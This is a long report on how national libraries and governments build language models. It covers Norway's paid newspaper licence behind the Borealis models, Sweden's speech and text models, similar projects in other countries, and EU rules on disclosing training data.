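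The National Library of Norway must wait a year before it uses an article. The clause is worded awkwardly in English, and the two parties explain it slightly differently. Kopinor says the articles must be more than one year old. The library counts back from the day it publishes a model, so a model released in August 2026 could include articles up to August 2025, but the library used articles only up to the end of 2024. The delay protects the newspapers' main business, since recent articles are worth the most.

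Clause 16 lets publishers withhold whole titles or single articles, before or after the agreement takes effect. They can also list articles that the library must delete, for example for defamation or privacy reasons, and the library must process an updated list every three months. Withdrawal affects only future training. If so many publishers leave that the remaining text no longer represents Norwegian newspapers in volume, language, genre and period, the library may renegotiate or end the agreement.

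An extended collective licence would also cover writers and publishers whom Kopinor does not represent, provided the Norwegian Industrial Property Office approves Kopinor as a representative organisation. If the law on such licences turns out not to apply to this kind of use, Kopinor and the library each pay half the cost of claims from these writers and publishers.

The library may train general models but not specialised models that could deliver news services. It may let Norwegian universities train models on the newspapers for research, but they must release the results under the library's licence. Clause 9 gives the library no right to pass the text to anyone else, so the dataset stays private even though the model Norway paid for is public. A company that wants the newspapers has to make its own deal with the publishers, and the library will then help to deliver the files.

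The agreement runs for a year at a time, but neither side can end it with ordinary notice before 1 January 2028. Models the library has already released stay available if the agreement ends.

### Who gets the 45 million kroner

The state pays 45 million kroner a year for the rights to one kind of text, adjusted for inflation from 2027. *Statsbudsjettet 2026*, the culture ministry's (Kultur- og likestillingsdepartementet) instructions to the library for the year, also lists a grant of 20 million kroner, less than half as much, for training Norwegian and Sámi models and making them available.

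Digi.no's *Rekordutbetaling til norske forfattere og utgivere* reports that Kopinor counted the 45 million as part of a record 263 million kroner it paid out in September 2026. In November the newspapers learned how they would share the money. *Historisk KI-avtale gir norske journalister flere tusen på konto før jul* (Greger, 2026) reports that half goes to publishers and half to the people who write for them. Photographers and video journalists get nothing, because the models are trained only on text. Before dividing the money among newspapers, the organisers set aside one pot for freelancers and another for the news agency NTB.

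The writers at each newspaper then split the newspaper's share equally, whether or not they belong to the union. Most will probably receive between 2,000 and 4,000 kroner. Staff at small local papers will often get more, in some cases close to 10,000, because fewer people share the money. Aftenposten, one of the country's largest newspapers, receives about 450,000 kroner. The journalists' union rejected individually calculated payments because they would have required dedicated staff and cost millions of kroner.

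This method is cheap to run, but it does not tie payment to use. A reporter with many articles in the corpus receives the same amount as a colleague who joined last year, whose work could not yet have been included. The sums are also too small to support much journalism. The union's leader, Dag Idar Tryggestad, puts more weight on the principle that journalism has a value for AI that someone must pay for.

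### The NB-License

The library releases the models under a licence of its own. It started from Apache 2.0, a common software licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the licensed work, and added restrictions to protect the newspapers. Section 4 of the National Library of Norway's *NB-License* (2026) forbids users to

- break applicable laws
- recreate training material intentionally
- advertise products with the names of the library or the publishers without permission
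- offer services to end users whose main purpose is to summarise, copy or replace the licensed newspapers, unless they have a separate agreement with the rights holders.

The publishers could accept a free model because of the last restriction. A Norwegian company may sell a customer service product built on Borealis, but may not use the model to run an app that summarises the newspapers in the corpus. Under the Kopinor agreement, publishers are exempt from this restriction as long as they keep their text in the corpus, which gives them a reason to stay.

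Under the Open Source Initiative's settled definition, an open source licence may not forbid particular uses. The library accepts that its licence is not open source because it restricts recreating training data and replacing newspapers, but it considers the licence friendly to business.

Anyone who passes on a model must pass on the restrictions. They also apply to a developer who trains another model to imitate Borealis using its synthetic text. A company that wants Norwegian synthetic text for its own model would probably prefer a source without these restrictions.

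The library has promised Kopinor that it will look for breaches, warn offenders and then cancel their licences. A user who loses the licence must stop using the model, but the library cannot remove the file from the user's computer. The ban on news services is easier to enforce because a service competing with newspapers must be visible to attract readers.

### The first Borealis models

On 26 May 2026 the National Library of Norway released five Borealis models, ranging from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, which it made by further training Google's Gemma 3. The library used very little newspaper text in this training. It used the agreement only for about 10,000 examples that teach a model to write headlines and opening paragraphs (National Library of Norway, 2026).

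Each size came in a "full" version, which used those examples, and an "open" version that was otherwise the same. The library tested both on an English knowledge test, its own test suite and *NorEval*, a benchmark built from 24 human-written datasets on understanding and producing Norwegian (Mikhailov, Enstad and colleagues, 2025).

The full models scored slightly better on some measures. The library calls this encouraging and expects larger differences once it has used the newspapers in pretraining. As in Mímir, however, it reports only each model's best score across several prompting set-ups, so the gain is weak evidence. The library says the models do best on Norwegian language and knowledge, while Gemma remains strong on several general measures.

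### Borealis 2

The second generation does use newspapers in pretraining. Two ministers attended the launch on 10 August 2026, and the library published a preview model on 21 August. NbAiLab's *borealis2-26b-a4b-preview*, the model card from the library's AI laboratory, describes a single size with 26 billion parameters. About 4 billion of these are active for any one token, so the model needs less computation to run than its total size suggests.

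The library started from the instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 4, continued pretraining it on a corpus called Aurora, and then trained it on examples of instructions and answers. The extra pretraining covered about 90 billion tokens, roughly one pass through Aurora, according to *nb-gpt-gemma4-26b-a4b-instruct-aurora-2604-pre* (2026), the hosting company Featherless' page for an intermediate version.

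Aurora has 35.9 billion distinct words. The library repeated text in smaller languages to give them more weight, which brought the total to 47.6 billion. The table groups the sources that the model card lists.

| Source | Distinct words, billions | Share | Share after repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 25.2 | 70% | 67% |
| PDF files from the web | 4.6 | 13% | 12% |
| Licensed newspapers | 3.5 | 10% | 13% |
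| Computer code and mathematics | 1.6 | 5% | 3% |
| The library's scanned books | 0.4 | 1% | 2% |
| Wikipedia, government documents and others | 0.6 | 2% | 2% |

The model was built to show that AI can respect copyright, but more than four fifths of its training text comes from the web, mostly from ready-made crawls that commercial developers can also download. The newspapers add to this scraped text but replace little of it. Writers whose web pages are in the crawls receive nothing from the agreement.

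The newspapers matter most for Nynorsk, which is less common than Bokmål, the other written form of Norwegian. They supply 29 per cent of the distinct Nynorsk words in Aurora, compared with 13 per cent for Bokmål. The library repeated all its Nynorsk text ten times. Commercial developers have little reason to build a model that writes good Nynorsk, so this may be the newspapers' most useful contribution.

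The model card for Borealis 2 gives no benchmark scores, so readers outside the library can't tell from it whether the model is better than the first Borealis, or than Gemma 4 without Norwegian training. Its Norwegian style has likely improved, but this isn't guaranteed. The developer deahmed reports in *gemma-4-E2B-it-danish* that further training on Danish made a small Gemma 4 model worse on a set of European benchmarks, and that a separate Danish project got the same result with a slightly larger one. This is one person's report, and both models are much smaller than Borealis 2, but they started from the same family.

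The library calls the release an experiment. It warns against using the model for high-stakes work because the model has not completed safety training and may follow harmful instructions.

Early downloads were modest. One day after its release, Borealis 2 had 293 downloads on Hugging Face, and a compressed version had 162 by late August. The largest first-generation model had 698 at the end of May. These early counts are weak evidence of lasting use, and one download can serve a whole municipality.

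Sigma2, the national computing provider, expects schools to be among the users. According to its *Norwegian language models Borealis and the compute behind it* (2026), Sigma2's chief executive opened her launch speech by describing a ninth-grader who would soon ask a chatbot on a school laptop for help with homework. Sigma2 also runs a national "AI factory" where public bodies and companies can test and adapt models before offering them to the public. It concedes that Norwegian models can't match the largest international ones in size, but argues that a model trained for one well-defined field can outperform them in that field.

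### Sámi

The government's commission covers the Sámi languages as well as Norwegian. Aurora contains about 50 million distinct words in six Sámi languages, or 0.14 per cent of the corpus, roughly the length of 600 novels. Northern Sámi accounts for 42 million of these words, Skolt Sámi for 1.2 million and Ume Sámi for only 4,290.

The licensed newspapers contributed only about 82,000 Sámi words, the length of one novel. Most of the rest came from web pages and PDF files. GiellaLT, a project at the university in Tromsø that develops language tools for Sámi, supplied about a quarter of the total, and the library's own scanned books supplied 5 per cent. The library repeated the text in the smaller Sámi languages ten times and the Northern Sámi text about three times, which gives these languages more weight in training but adds no new vocabulary.

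The model card recommends Borealis 2 for Norwegian and English and does not list Sámi among its intended uses. The first Borealis models were also weaker on some Sámi tasks than NorMistral, a Norwegian model family built on Mistral's models. Sigma2 says the Borealis family includes separate work on Sámi models, and that it expanded its supercomputer, Olivia, partly to meet demand for Norwegian and Sámi models. Paying newspapers will not solve the shortage of Sámi text, but money for scanning Sámi books and for recording and transcribing speech might do more for the Sámi languages.

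### Google's foundation

The day after the launch, the commentator Nygård-Hansen (2026), in *Norge betalte for teksten, men grunnmodellen er Googles*, welcomed the payment to newspapers but objected to calling the result sovereign. Norway controls its own training data, how it adapts the models, and where it runs them, but an important part of the technology still comes from an American company.

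Although the parties criticise an industry "largely based on unlawful use of copyrighted works" in the agreement's preamble, under clause 11 the agreement has no bearing on how the library's base models were trained. The library can show that it paid for its newspapers, but it can't offer the same assurance about the text Gemma was originally trained on.

The library's IT director, Wilfred Østgulen, told the launch audience that starting from Google's models was the only way to have a chance. The Mímir results support this, since starting from an existing model helped far more than adding the publishers' text. A budget of 20 million kroner would not pay for a competitive model built from scratch. Smaller models derived from Gemma also offer practical independence, since a hospital or municipality can run them on its own machines and keep sensitive data in-house. Nygård-Hansen ran a 4-billion-parameter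 Borealis model on an ordinary laptop.

Borealis 2 depends on Gemma 4, which Google DeepMind released under Apache 2.0. Google cannot revoke that licence from users who comply with it, so it cannot shut down Borealis 2. Google's terms are looser than Norway's, because the NB-License adds restrictions that Gemma 4 doesn't have. The dependence is a risk for later generations, because if Google stopped releasing open weights, the library would have to find another starting point or keep building on an ageing model.

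The University of Oslo's *NorOLMo dashboard* tracks a Norwegian model with a different starting point, OLMo 2, a 13-billion-parameter model whose developers disclosed its training data. Building on OLMo 2 would resolve the complaint about undisclosed text, although the foundation would still be American. Writing for the Language Council of Norway, Teigland (2026) calls in *Norden sammen for bedre språkmodeller* for the Nordic countries to develop models together, since the region is a small market for the technology giants and its interests sometimes differ from theirs. The Nordic countries have recently set up a joint AI centre with the Baltic states, which could share the cost.

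### The 2027 budget

Kopinor and the library have also finished negotiating an agreement on books. It cannot take effect without money, and the budget the government presented on 7 October 2026 provided none. The budget does fund the second year of the newspaper agreement.

A week later the heads of Kopinor, the publishers' association and the association of non-fiction writers and translators protested in the newspaper Klassekampen. In the longer version, Kopinor's *Halvgjort er ikke velgjort, Lubna!* ("Half done is not well done, Lubna!", 2026), they call it rather pointless for the government to stop its own project halfway. They argue that newspapers cannot replace books, which offer long connected texts, complex reasoning, specialist knowledge and a wider range of styles. They also remind the culture minister, Lubna Jaffery, that a year earlier she had presented the project as a way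 to speed up work on language models and protect Norwegian language and culture.

The rights holders cite no official explanation for the omission. The government has publicly justified the programme in general terms. At the launch, Jaffery spoke of language, copyright and national preparedness, while the digitalisation minister, Karianne Tung, emphasised competitiveness, productivity and security. These reasons apply to books at least as well as to newspapers.

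Timing and cost probably played a part. The newspaper agreement cannot normally end before 2028, so its money for 2027 was already committed, while a book agreement would be new spending. Books could also be expensive. The 45 million kroner for newspapers buys a year's use of 3.5 billion words, or about 13 kroner per thousand. At that rate, the 18 billion words of copyrighted books that the library assembled for Mímir would cost about 230 million kroner a year. The negotiated price may be much lower, but even a quarter of that would exceed the payment for newspapers.

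The rights holders say books would undoubtedly give the models a much better foundation. The Mímir results don't justify that much confidence, because the publishers' text added almost nothing when training started from an existing model, as the library's training now does. Their argument about long texts is stronger, because Mímir could not test it.

### Could other countries copy the scheme?

Norway started with advantages that take time to build, even with funding. The library already had digital copies of most of the country's newspapers, so the 45 million kroner pays only for permission. One society could negotiate for nearly all rights holders, and Norwegian law provides a way to include the rest. Sweden has similar licensing traditions but would also have to pay for much more scanning.

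Norway gained mainly legal certainty and consent. Its library can release a model for commercial use with the publishers' agreement, while Sweden's library relies on the untested research exception, which several other public developers avoid. A government that wants its public bodies and businesses to rely on the model has good reason to pay for a licence, even if the newspapers improve the model only slightly.

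Norway's price is a poor guide for other countries. Pernille Børset, who heads the legal department of the Norwegian Media Businesses' Association, told Greger that the right price had been hard to set because nobody had done this before. The association intends to review the sum and the terms. A country with a larger press might have to pay much more. After the first two years, Norway's payment depends on a new budget decision every year, and publishers in a country with less stable politics would have reason to ask for a longer commitment.

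Before the next negotiation, the library could repeat what it did in May by training a second Borealis 2 without the newspapers and publishing the scores of both models. Norway and other governments could then see how much the licensed text adds to a modern model. Either side can give notice until 30 September 2027, so there is time to do this before the state decides whether to keep paying.

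## Models built by other national libraries and states

Norway is unusual in paying publishers for recent text and then training a general-purpose model on it. Other countries have relied on copyright exceptions, older books or the open web, and their libraries have mostly built small models that each do one job. Sweden's national library, Kungliga biblioteket, has done this the longest. Its laboratory, KBLab, has produced about 80 models, and the library says that universities, public agencies and others use them, often as components of larger systems.

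### Swedish models for sorting text and transcribing speech

KB-BERT, from 2020, was the first of these models to find wide use. It is a type of model that Google introduced in 2018. These models learn by filling in missing words, and developers then adapt them to label, sort or search text. They don't write answers. The library trained KB-BERT on about 3 billion words, most of them from its digitised newspapers. Statistics Sweden now uses it to help produce statistics and to analyse free-text answers in questionnaires.

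Speech recognition came next. In *Hearing voices at the National Library* (2022), Malmsten, Haffenden and Börjeson describe VoxRex, a model they trained on recordings sampled from the library's millions of hours of speech. They tried to balance regional dialects in the sample. VoxRex outperformed the existing Swedish models.

The library's best-documented success is KB-Whisper, VoxRex's successor. Its training started from the weights of Whisper, OpenAI's open-weight speech model. Vesterbacka, Rekathati and colleagues (2025), in *Swedish Whispers; Leveraging a Massive Speech Corpus for Swedish Speech Recognition*, note that only 2,119 of the 680,000 hours of speech used to train Whisper were Swedish. They collected 56,514 hours of Swedish speech, about 27 times as much.

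Most of this material came from outside the library. Recordings of parliamentary debates, with the official record as a transcript, made up 39 per cent of the hours. The public broadcaster SVT supplied 33 per cent and YouTube channels 13 per cent. The library's own television archive accounted for only 15 per cent, although the team started with 150,000 hours from 15 channels. Much of that had no matching subtitles, repeated other broadcasts or contained no Swedish speech.

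Subtitles often shorten what people say, which makes them poor transcripts. The team therefore ran every clip through OpenAI's largest model and VoxRex, and discarded clips whose subtitles or minutes differed too much from the machine transcripts. It trained first on all the clips that remained and then on the 8,533 hours with the closest match. It also added 100 hours without speech, because Whisper sometimes outputs words during silence.

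The table gives word error rates, which count wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words in the correct transcript. Each cell has OpenAI's score first and KB-Whisper's second.

| Model size | Parameters | FLEURS | Common Voice | NST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 39 million | 59.2 → 13.2 | 67.8 → 12.9 | 85.2 → 11.2 |
| Base | 74 million | 39.6 → 9.1 | 52.1 → 8.7 | 53.4 → 7.8 |
| Small | 244 million | 20.6 → 7.3 | 26.4 → 6.4 | 26.4 → 6.6 |
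| Medium | 769 million | 12.1 → 6.6 | 15.8 → 5.4 | 17.1 → 5.8 |
| Large | 1.55 billion | 7.8 → 5.4 | 9.5 → 4.1 | 11.3 → 5.2 |

The largest KB-Whisper model made 47 per cent fewer errors than OpenAI's largest model, averaged over the three tests. The NST result slightly overstates its accuracy, because the model's training data included other recordings from the same collection. On FLEURS, which the team kept out of training, it made 31 per cent fewer errors.

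KB-Whisper's smaller models matter more in practice than its larger ones. The "small" version beat OpenAI's largest model on all three tests with about a sixth of the parameters, so a public agency can transcribe interviews on an ordinary laptop without sending them to a company. Training all five sizes took about 27,500 GPU-hours on a European supercomputer, a tenth of what Norway's Mímir experiment used.

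These tests mostly consist of people reading sentences aloud, so they provide little evidence about conversation or strong dialects. Only 54 hours of the training data were dialect recordings, and Vesterbacka and colleagues admit that their filter may have thrown out good dialect material only because OpenAI's model could not transcribe it. They compared KB-Whisper only with Whisper, whose largest version dates from 2023, and not with newer transcription services hosted by companies.

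### Why Sweden shares weights and keeps the data

Kungliga biblioteket's 2026 report to the government argues that Sweden has enough skilled people and, through European supercomputers, enough computing power to develop small and medium-sized models, but lacks training data. Libraries and archives hold a great deal of it but can't easily pass it on. Giving deposited works to another organisation may count as making them available to the public, which requires permission from many rights holders. Even sending a temporary copy to a supercomputing centre is complicated and reduces the library's control. The library also worries that public collections could gradually end up in private hands.

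The library proposes sharing its models while keeping the data where it is. If it publishes a model's weights, a university or agency can continue training the model on its own documents without access to the library's data. The library wants the government to make open weights the norm for publicly funded Swedish models, so that each new project builds on the last. It argues that this would be legally safe because its models neither contain nor reproduce protected works.

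That description is reasonable for KB-BERT and KB-Whisper, but it would be much harder to defend for a model that generates text, as Rosén recognised in the legal opinion.

The weights are also less useful for building later models than the library suggests. It built KB-Whisper from Whisper, a better foreign model, rather than by training VoxRex further, and used VoxRex only to check transcripts. When a better base model than Whisper appears, a university with only the KB-Whisper weights will not be able to transfer the Swedish training to it. Someone with the recordings will have to repeat the training, and for the television material that means the library or the broadcasters.

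The library shared the data it could, publishing the parliamentary recordings as RixVox-v2, a dataset of 23,500 hours of transcribed speech. Its permissive licence lets anyone use the recordings to improve other speech models. Parliament had spent decades recording its debates and had digitised its older papers, and a separate research project had structured the minutes. The library says the material would have been unusable if any of these steps had been missing.

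### What the Swedish programme costs

The library says its present funding, including 30 million kronor that the government recently added for storage and computing, is enough to maintain its current capacity. It estimates that serving the whole public sector would take another 40 million kronor a year: 15 million for technical operations, 15 million for developing models and 10 million for digitisation. A government commission on productivity had guessed at 50 to 100 million. The Swedish and Norwegian currencies are worth roughly the same, so the library's estimate is a little less than Norway pays each year for the rights to its newspapers.

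The estimate is low partly because it includes little scanning. In 2021 a government inquiry proposed spending 800 million kronor over three years to digitise the collections of the national library, the national archives and the heritage board. The library reports that Sweden has still not carried out a major national digitisation programme. Ten million kronor a year will not pay for one, so new models would have to rely mainly on broadcasts, websites and what the library has already scanned.

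The costs also continue after training, because staff must update, document and secure a model for as long as agencies depend on it. The library warns that even a short break in funding could disperse a team that would be slow and expensive to rebuild.

### Early projects in Spain and Finland

Spain had a much larger supply of text than Sweden. *MarIA* (2021) presents four Spanish models trained on the national library's web archive. The archive's crawls from 2009 to 2019 yielded 135 billion words after cleaning and deduplication. Two of the models were the same general type as KB-BERT and had 117 million and 355 million parameters, according to *A Survey of Spanish Clinical Language Models* (2023). The other two used OpenAI's GPT-2 design and could write text. The MarIA models outperformed earlier Spanish models on a range of language tasks.

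Anyone could download the models built from the Spanish national library's text, but the text itself was harder to get. *esCorpius* (2022), which describes another Spanish corpus, leaves the library's corpus out of its comparison because it was not available. The esCorpius team instead collected 50 billion tokens of Spanish from Common Crawl, a general web crawl.

The Barcelona Supercomputing Center, which trained MarIA, has since built Salamandra, a family of models covering 35 European languages. The largest has 40 billion parameters, more than fifty times as many as the largest MarIA model. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) includes tests in Spanish, Catalan, Basque and Galician. *La Leaderboard* (2025), by Grandury, Aula-Blasco and colleagues, describes a public leaderboard that ranks models on the languages of Spain and Latin American varieties of Spanish.

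Finland's national library took part in a similar project two years after MarIA. *FinGPT* (Luukkonen, Komulainen and colleagues, 2023) describes seven models trained from scratch on Finnish alone, the largest with 13 billion parameters. The team combined web crawls, news, social media and electronic books, but got only about 38 billion tokens. By the rule of twenty tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model of about 2 billion parameters, so they repeated the text around eight times.

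The same team also continued training BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, on Finnish text and some of BLOOM's original data. The Turku university group behind FinGPT later worked with the company Silo AI on Poro, a 2024 model trained on a mix of Finnish, English and computer code. Its 2025 successor, Poro 2, was built on Meta's Llama 3.1. Developers in both Finland and Norway therefore concluded that adapting a large foreign model serves a small language better than starting from text in that language.

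### Denmark supplies data and France works with industry

Denmark's Royal Library has concentrated on supplying data to others. It merged with several university libraries in 2017, so it already serves many of the researchers who might use the data. It prepares datasets on request, publishes programming guides for working with them, and puts out-of-copyright material in an open repository. Some of its historical and public data went into Danish Foundation Models, a project that universities run with companies.

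In 2025 this project released a model that started from Comma, which was trained only on openly licensed and public domain text, and continued its training on a mixture of open Danish and English text. Anyone can inspect all of the training data, including the base model's, which is impossible for models built on Gemma or Llama. However, Comma is a weaker base model than either of those.

The French national library began working with AI around 2018 and opened a dedicated laboratory, the DataLab, in 2021. Its digital library, Gallica, contains millions of documents. The library develops its own experimental models with universities and runs larger projects with private companies. The most ambitious is ArGiMi, a state-supported consortium to build large French language models. Its members include the company Mistral and the national audiovisual institute, INA.

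The library and INA published a legal guide for such projects in April 2026. They concluded that the research exception covers works they hold through legal deposit, but only on their own premises. A French company could therefore help train a model on recent books inside the library but could not take the books away. This is more restrictive than in Sweden, where the national library sometimes makes copies to train models on a European supercomputer.

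French libraries may need industry partners more than the Swedish library does, because they want large general models. Such partnerships also risk what Terras, in Oehlschläger and Wenzel's collection, calls "library-washing", since Mistral's models already write good French and may gain little from the French libraries' text.

### Asking the writers

The Dutch project GPT-NL set out to obtain every text lawfully and train a general model from scratch. In 2023 the government gave €13.5 million to the research institute TNO, the academic computing organisation SURF and the Netherlands Forensic Institute. Collecting text they were allowed to use took the partners a long time, and they began the main training run only in mid-2025. Later that year the news publishers' association and the news agency ANP agreed to contribute their archives.

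Sharing GPT-NL's revenue with the publishers costs taxpayers less than Norway's fixed fee, but the publishers carry the risk that customers prefer a better foreign model. It also gives the publishers a stronger interest in the model's success than Norway's newspapers have.

In early 2024 the Dutch national library changed the terms of its online collections to stop companies from harvesting them for AI training without permission, and instructed their crawlers not to collect the material. This does not necessarily mean that the library wants to supply training data itself.

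Singapore's government had set aside 70 million Singapore dollars for a national language model programme when, in March 2024, one of its agencies emailed local writers to ask whether it could train on their work. The email gave few details about payment or how the agency would protect the texts, and many writers refused. Some objected to the short deadline, and others to any use of their work for training.

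The writers' refusal is striking because Singapore's copyright law already allows anyone with lawful access to a book to train on it, so the government arguably didn't need their permission. Writers who get a vague request may conclude that their answer makes little difference, whereas Norway's newspapers negotiated their terms in advance. Singapore developed its models without the writers' cooperation. AI Singapore, the national programme that builds the SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages, trained the first versions from scratch and later built on models from Google, Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba.

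### Apertus and the open web

Switzerland built a public model, Apertus, without drawing on a national library. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. It was trained from scratch on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, using up to 4,096 GPUs (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., *Apertus*, 2025). That is about seven times as many tokens as Common Corpus contains. About 40 per cent of the text was in languages other than English.

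The team took nearly all the text from existing web crawls, so its main contribution to provenance was removing pages from sites that had since blocked AI crawlers. A page collected in 2015 normally stays in a crawl whatever its owner later decides. The team listed the million English and million non-English web domains that contributed the most text, fetched each site's robots.txt file as it stood in January 2025, and deleted every page from sites that blocked AI crawlers by then, including pages collected as far back as 2013. This removed about 8 per cent of the English text and 4 per cent of the rest.

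The team treated a site without an available robots.txt file as permitting use, and did not check smaller sites outside the two lists. A robots.txt file also reflects the wishes of the site's owner, who may not be the author of its content. But the procedure takes few enough resources for any developer to copy, and the same researchers had already found that respecting opt-outs barely affected general test scores.

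The training data contained almost no books. The team included 2.4 billion tokens from Project Gutenberg, a collection of old books, to measure how readily the model memorised long literary texts. To prevent memorisation, the team used a training method that ignores about 2 per cent of tokens when correcting the model's predictions, so the model can't learn a whole passage exactly. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that this suppressed word-for-word recall even of passages that appeared 128 times in the training data.

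The Swiss team looked for Swiss material and found many sources, but only four were suitably available and licensed: Swiss websites, court decisions, parliamentary proceedings and texts in Romansh, the smallest national language. These total about 6.8 billion tokens. The team published the collection but left it out of pretraining to keep the model "as neutral as possible", so the model learned about Switzerland mainly from the same web pages as other models. The team used Romansh only in the later stage that teaches the model to follow instructions, with about 47,000 examples.

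### How Apertus compares with commercial models

In October 2026 the project released Apertus 1.5, with further training for both models and the added ability to process images and sound. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) compares the new versions with open-weights models from large companies. The table gives percentage scores with the models' optional step-by-step reasoning turned off. Global-MMLU tests academic knowledge in many languages, SwitzerlandQA tests knowledge of Switzerland, MATH-500 contains competition problems, and IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions. EuroLLM is an EU-funded model for European languages.

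| Model | Parameters | Global-MMLU | SwitzerlandQA | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 | 70 billion | 66.5 | 69.8 | 64.0 | 87.8 |
| EuroLLM | 22 billion | 58.2 | 66.3 | 43.2 | 71.2 |
| Llama 3.3 (Meta) | 70 billion | 77.7 | 74.2 | 75.0 | 90.2 |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | 31 billion | 84.7 | 77.8 | 96.4 | 90.9 |
| Qwen3.5 (Alibaba) | 27 billion | 83.0 | 74.3 | 89.6 | 88.0 |
| Apertus 1.5 | 8 billion | 59.4 | 64.6 | 51.2 | 87.1 |
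| Qwen3.5 (Alibaba) | 9 billion | 74.6 | 67.9 | 87.2 | 84.3 |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 8 billion | 56.9 | 60.2 | 47.6 | 75.0 |

The smaller Apertus model beats Meta's older model of the same size on all four tests and follows instructions better than Alibaba's. The larger Apertus trails the commercial models on all four. Google's Gemma 4, with less than half as many parameters, even answered more questions about Switzerland correctly than the larger Apertus. Reasoning step by step raised the larger Apertus's MATH-500 score to 73.6, still well behind the commercial models. The comparison covers only models that anyone can download, which excludes the strongest commercial systems, so the full gap is wider.

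Apertus seems to be about as good as Qwen at language itself, and the large differences are in knowledge, mathematics and coding. Before instruction training, the larger Apertus averaged 52.3 per cent on six multilingual tests, mostly of language understanding and common sense, against 53.6 for Qwen3.5. The smaller Apertus scored 49.5, against 48.3 for its Qwen rival.

Openness alone cannot explain the gap either. K2-V2, a model of the same size whose builders also disclose their training data, scored 77.7 on Global-MMLU, the same as Meta's Llama. The opt-outs probably had little effect on Apertus's performance. Commercial developers have more money for experiments and for the later stages of training, and Apertus's results suggest that those stages matter a lot. Post-training alone raised the larger model's average on the team's main test suite from 52.2 to 61.2 per cent after the first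 round of instruction training.

### Where a library's text makes the difference

Sweden's speech model did so well because OpenAI had used very little Swedish in training, and Swedish public bodies could add thousands of hours of transcribed speech. A national library is less able to improve a general assistant's mathematics or coding, because its collections contain little that would help and companies already spend heavily on those skills. The Mímir results suggest a similar limit for Norwegian text.

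Specialised models can outperform a much larger public model. Xu and colleagues report that Apertus 1.5 recognises speech well in less common languages, but that dedicated speech models are still better at transcribing English and other widely spoken languages.

Narrow tools also match what Swedish agencies told the library they need. The tax agency and the financial regulator said their information was scattered across old systems and formats, and the e-health agency wanted to search its internal documents by meaning as well as keyword. Several agencies wanted answers with sources that staff could check. The tax agency saw some value in answering routine questions automatically, but warned that a chatbot's invented or vague answers could mislead the public and damage trust.

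Oehlschläger and Wenzel's collection includes projects that automate cataloguing in Belgium and Luxembourg, recommend books to library users in Lithuania and recognise the front pages of digitised newspapers. Only Norway's contribution presents the library as a provider of large language models.

General assistants can now do many of these jobs, including sorting survey answers and summarising documents, and they improve without any work by a library. This may make some of the 80 Swedish models redundant. For official statistics, though, a small model that never changes has an advantage. Statistics Sweden told the library that others must be able to examine and reproduce its results, including those that depend on AI. The agency can keep a copy of KB-BERT and run the same version in ten years, while a company may change or withdraw a model it hosts at any time.

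## Whether public suppliers disclose more about training data

Public builders usually describe their training text in more detail than commercial developers do, but those that draw most on recent library collections can publish the least of that text. An agency that keeps a fixed copy of a model can repeat its results for years. To find out why the model makes a particular mistake, or whether it learned from a particular book, people also need to know which text its developer used.

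### Five levels of disclosure

Developers disclose their training data at roughly five levels:

- nothing
- a summary by category, such as "web pages" or "licensed data"
- a list of sources, which names each collection and ideally gives its size
- item-level metadata, meaning a record for every book, article or web page
- the full text.

A novelist who wants to know whether a model was trained on her books can learn from a summary by category only that the developer used some books. A list of sources would let her narrow the search to a few collections, and item-level metadata would let her find out whether her books are included. She doesn't need the full text, but researchers do if they want to search a corpus for test questions or planted documents, or train a comparable model.

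### What EU law asks for

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory notice and template for the public summary of training content*. The duty also covers free and open-source models, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. It began on 2 August 2025. Providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before then, and may leave gaps in them if they explain why they can't recover the information.

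According to CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data*, the EU's summary form requires a provider to identify itself and the model, give the types and sizes of data, and list its sources under headings such as public datasets, licensed private data and scraped web content. *Just in time EU AI Office publishes template*, a briefing from the law firm Slaughter and May, adds that the form requires less information about licensed data and that providers may disclose more than the minimum. They must post the summary on their own website and wherever they distribute the model.

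On the five-level scale, a properly completed form falls between a summary by category and a list of sources. The digital rights organisation Open Future, which had proposed the categories that the Commission adopted, objects in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission settled for broad size ranges instead of exact figures. Jensen (2026), in *Copyright enforcement in the artificial intelligence environment*, a report to the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, quotes the newspaper publishers' association News Media Europe calling the template "alarmingly superficial". The association wants developers to name every website they scrape and to answer rights holders' questions by a deadline.

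Jensen's draft resolution calls on countries to presume that a commercial system was trained on protected works if its developer doesn't meet transparency requirements. This could change companies' behaviour more than a longer disclosure form would, because companies that keep quiet now make it harder for authors to prove their case, and they would lose that advantage. The Assembly can only recommend such a rule to governments.

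### What companies have published

For the first year, the Commission could not enforce the duty to publish summaries of training data. By March 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none, according to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* in Tech Policy Press. Google's documentation for Gemini 3 Pro named some categories of data, including synthetic data and data from the company's own operations. But Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* argues that major providers were not meeting even the template's reduced standard.

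The Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million since 2 August 2026 (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Five days later, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, published its first count under the new regime, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). AIAL gave the summaries an average grade of C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness.

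Most providers said they had used Common Crawl but did not say which of its dated versions, so nobody could look up the pages. Under the template, companies are supposed to list the domains they crawled, but no provider named them. Mistral left out the name of its crawler, which site owners need to block it. Finding the summaries took a lot of searching, and OpenAI had put its own on a general help page about the AI Act.

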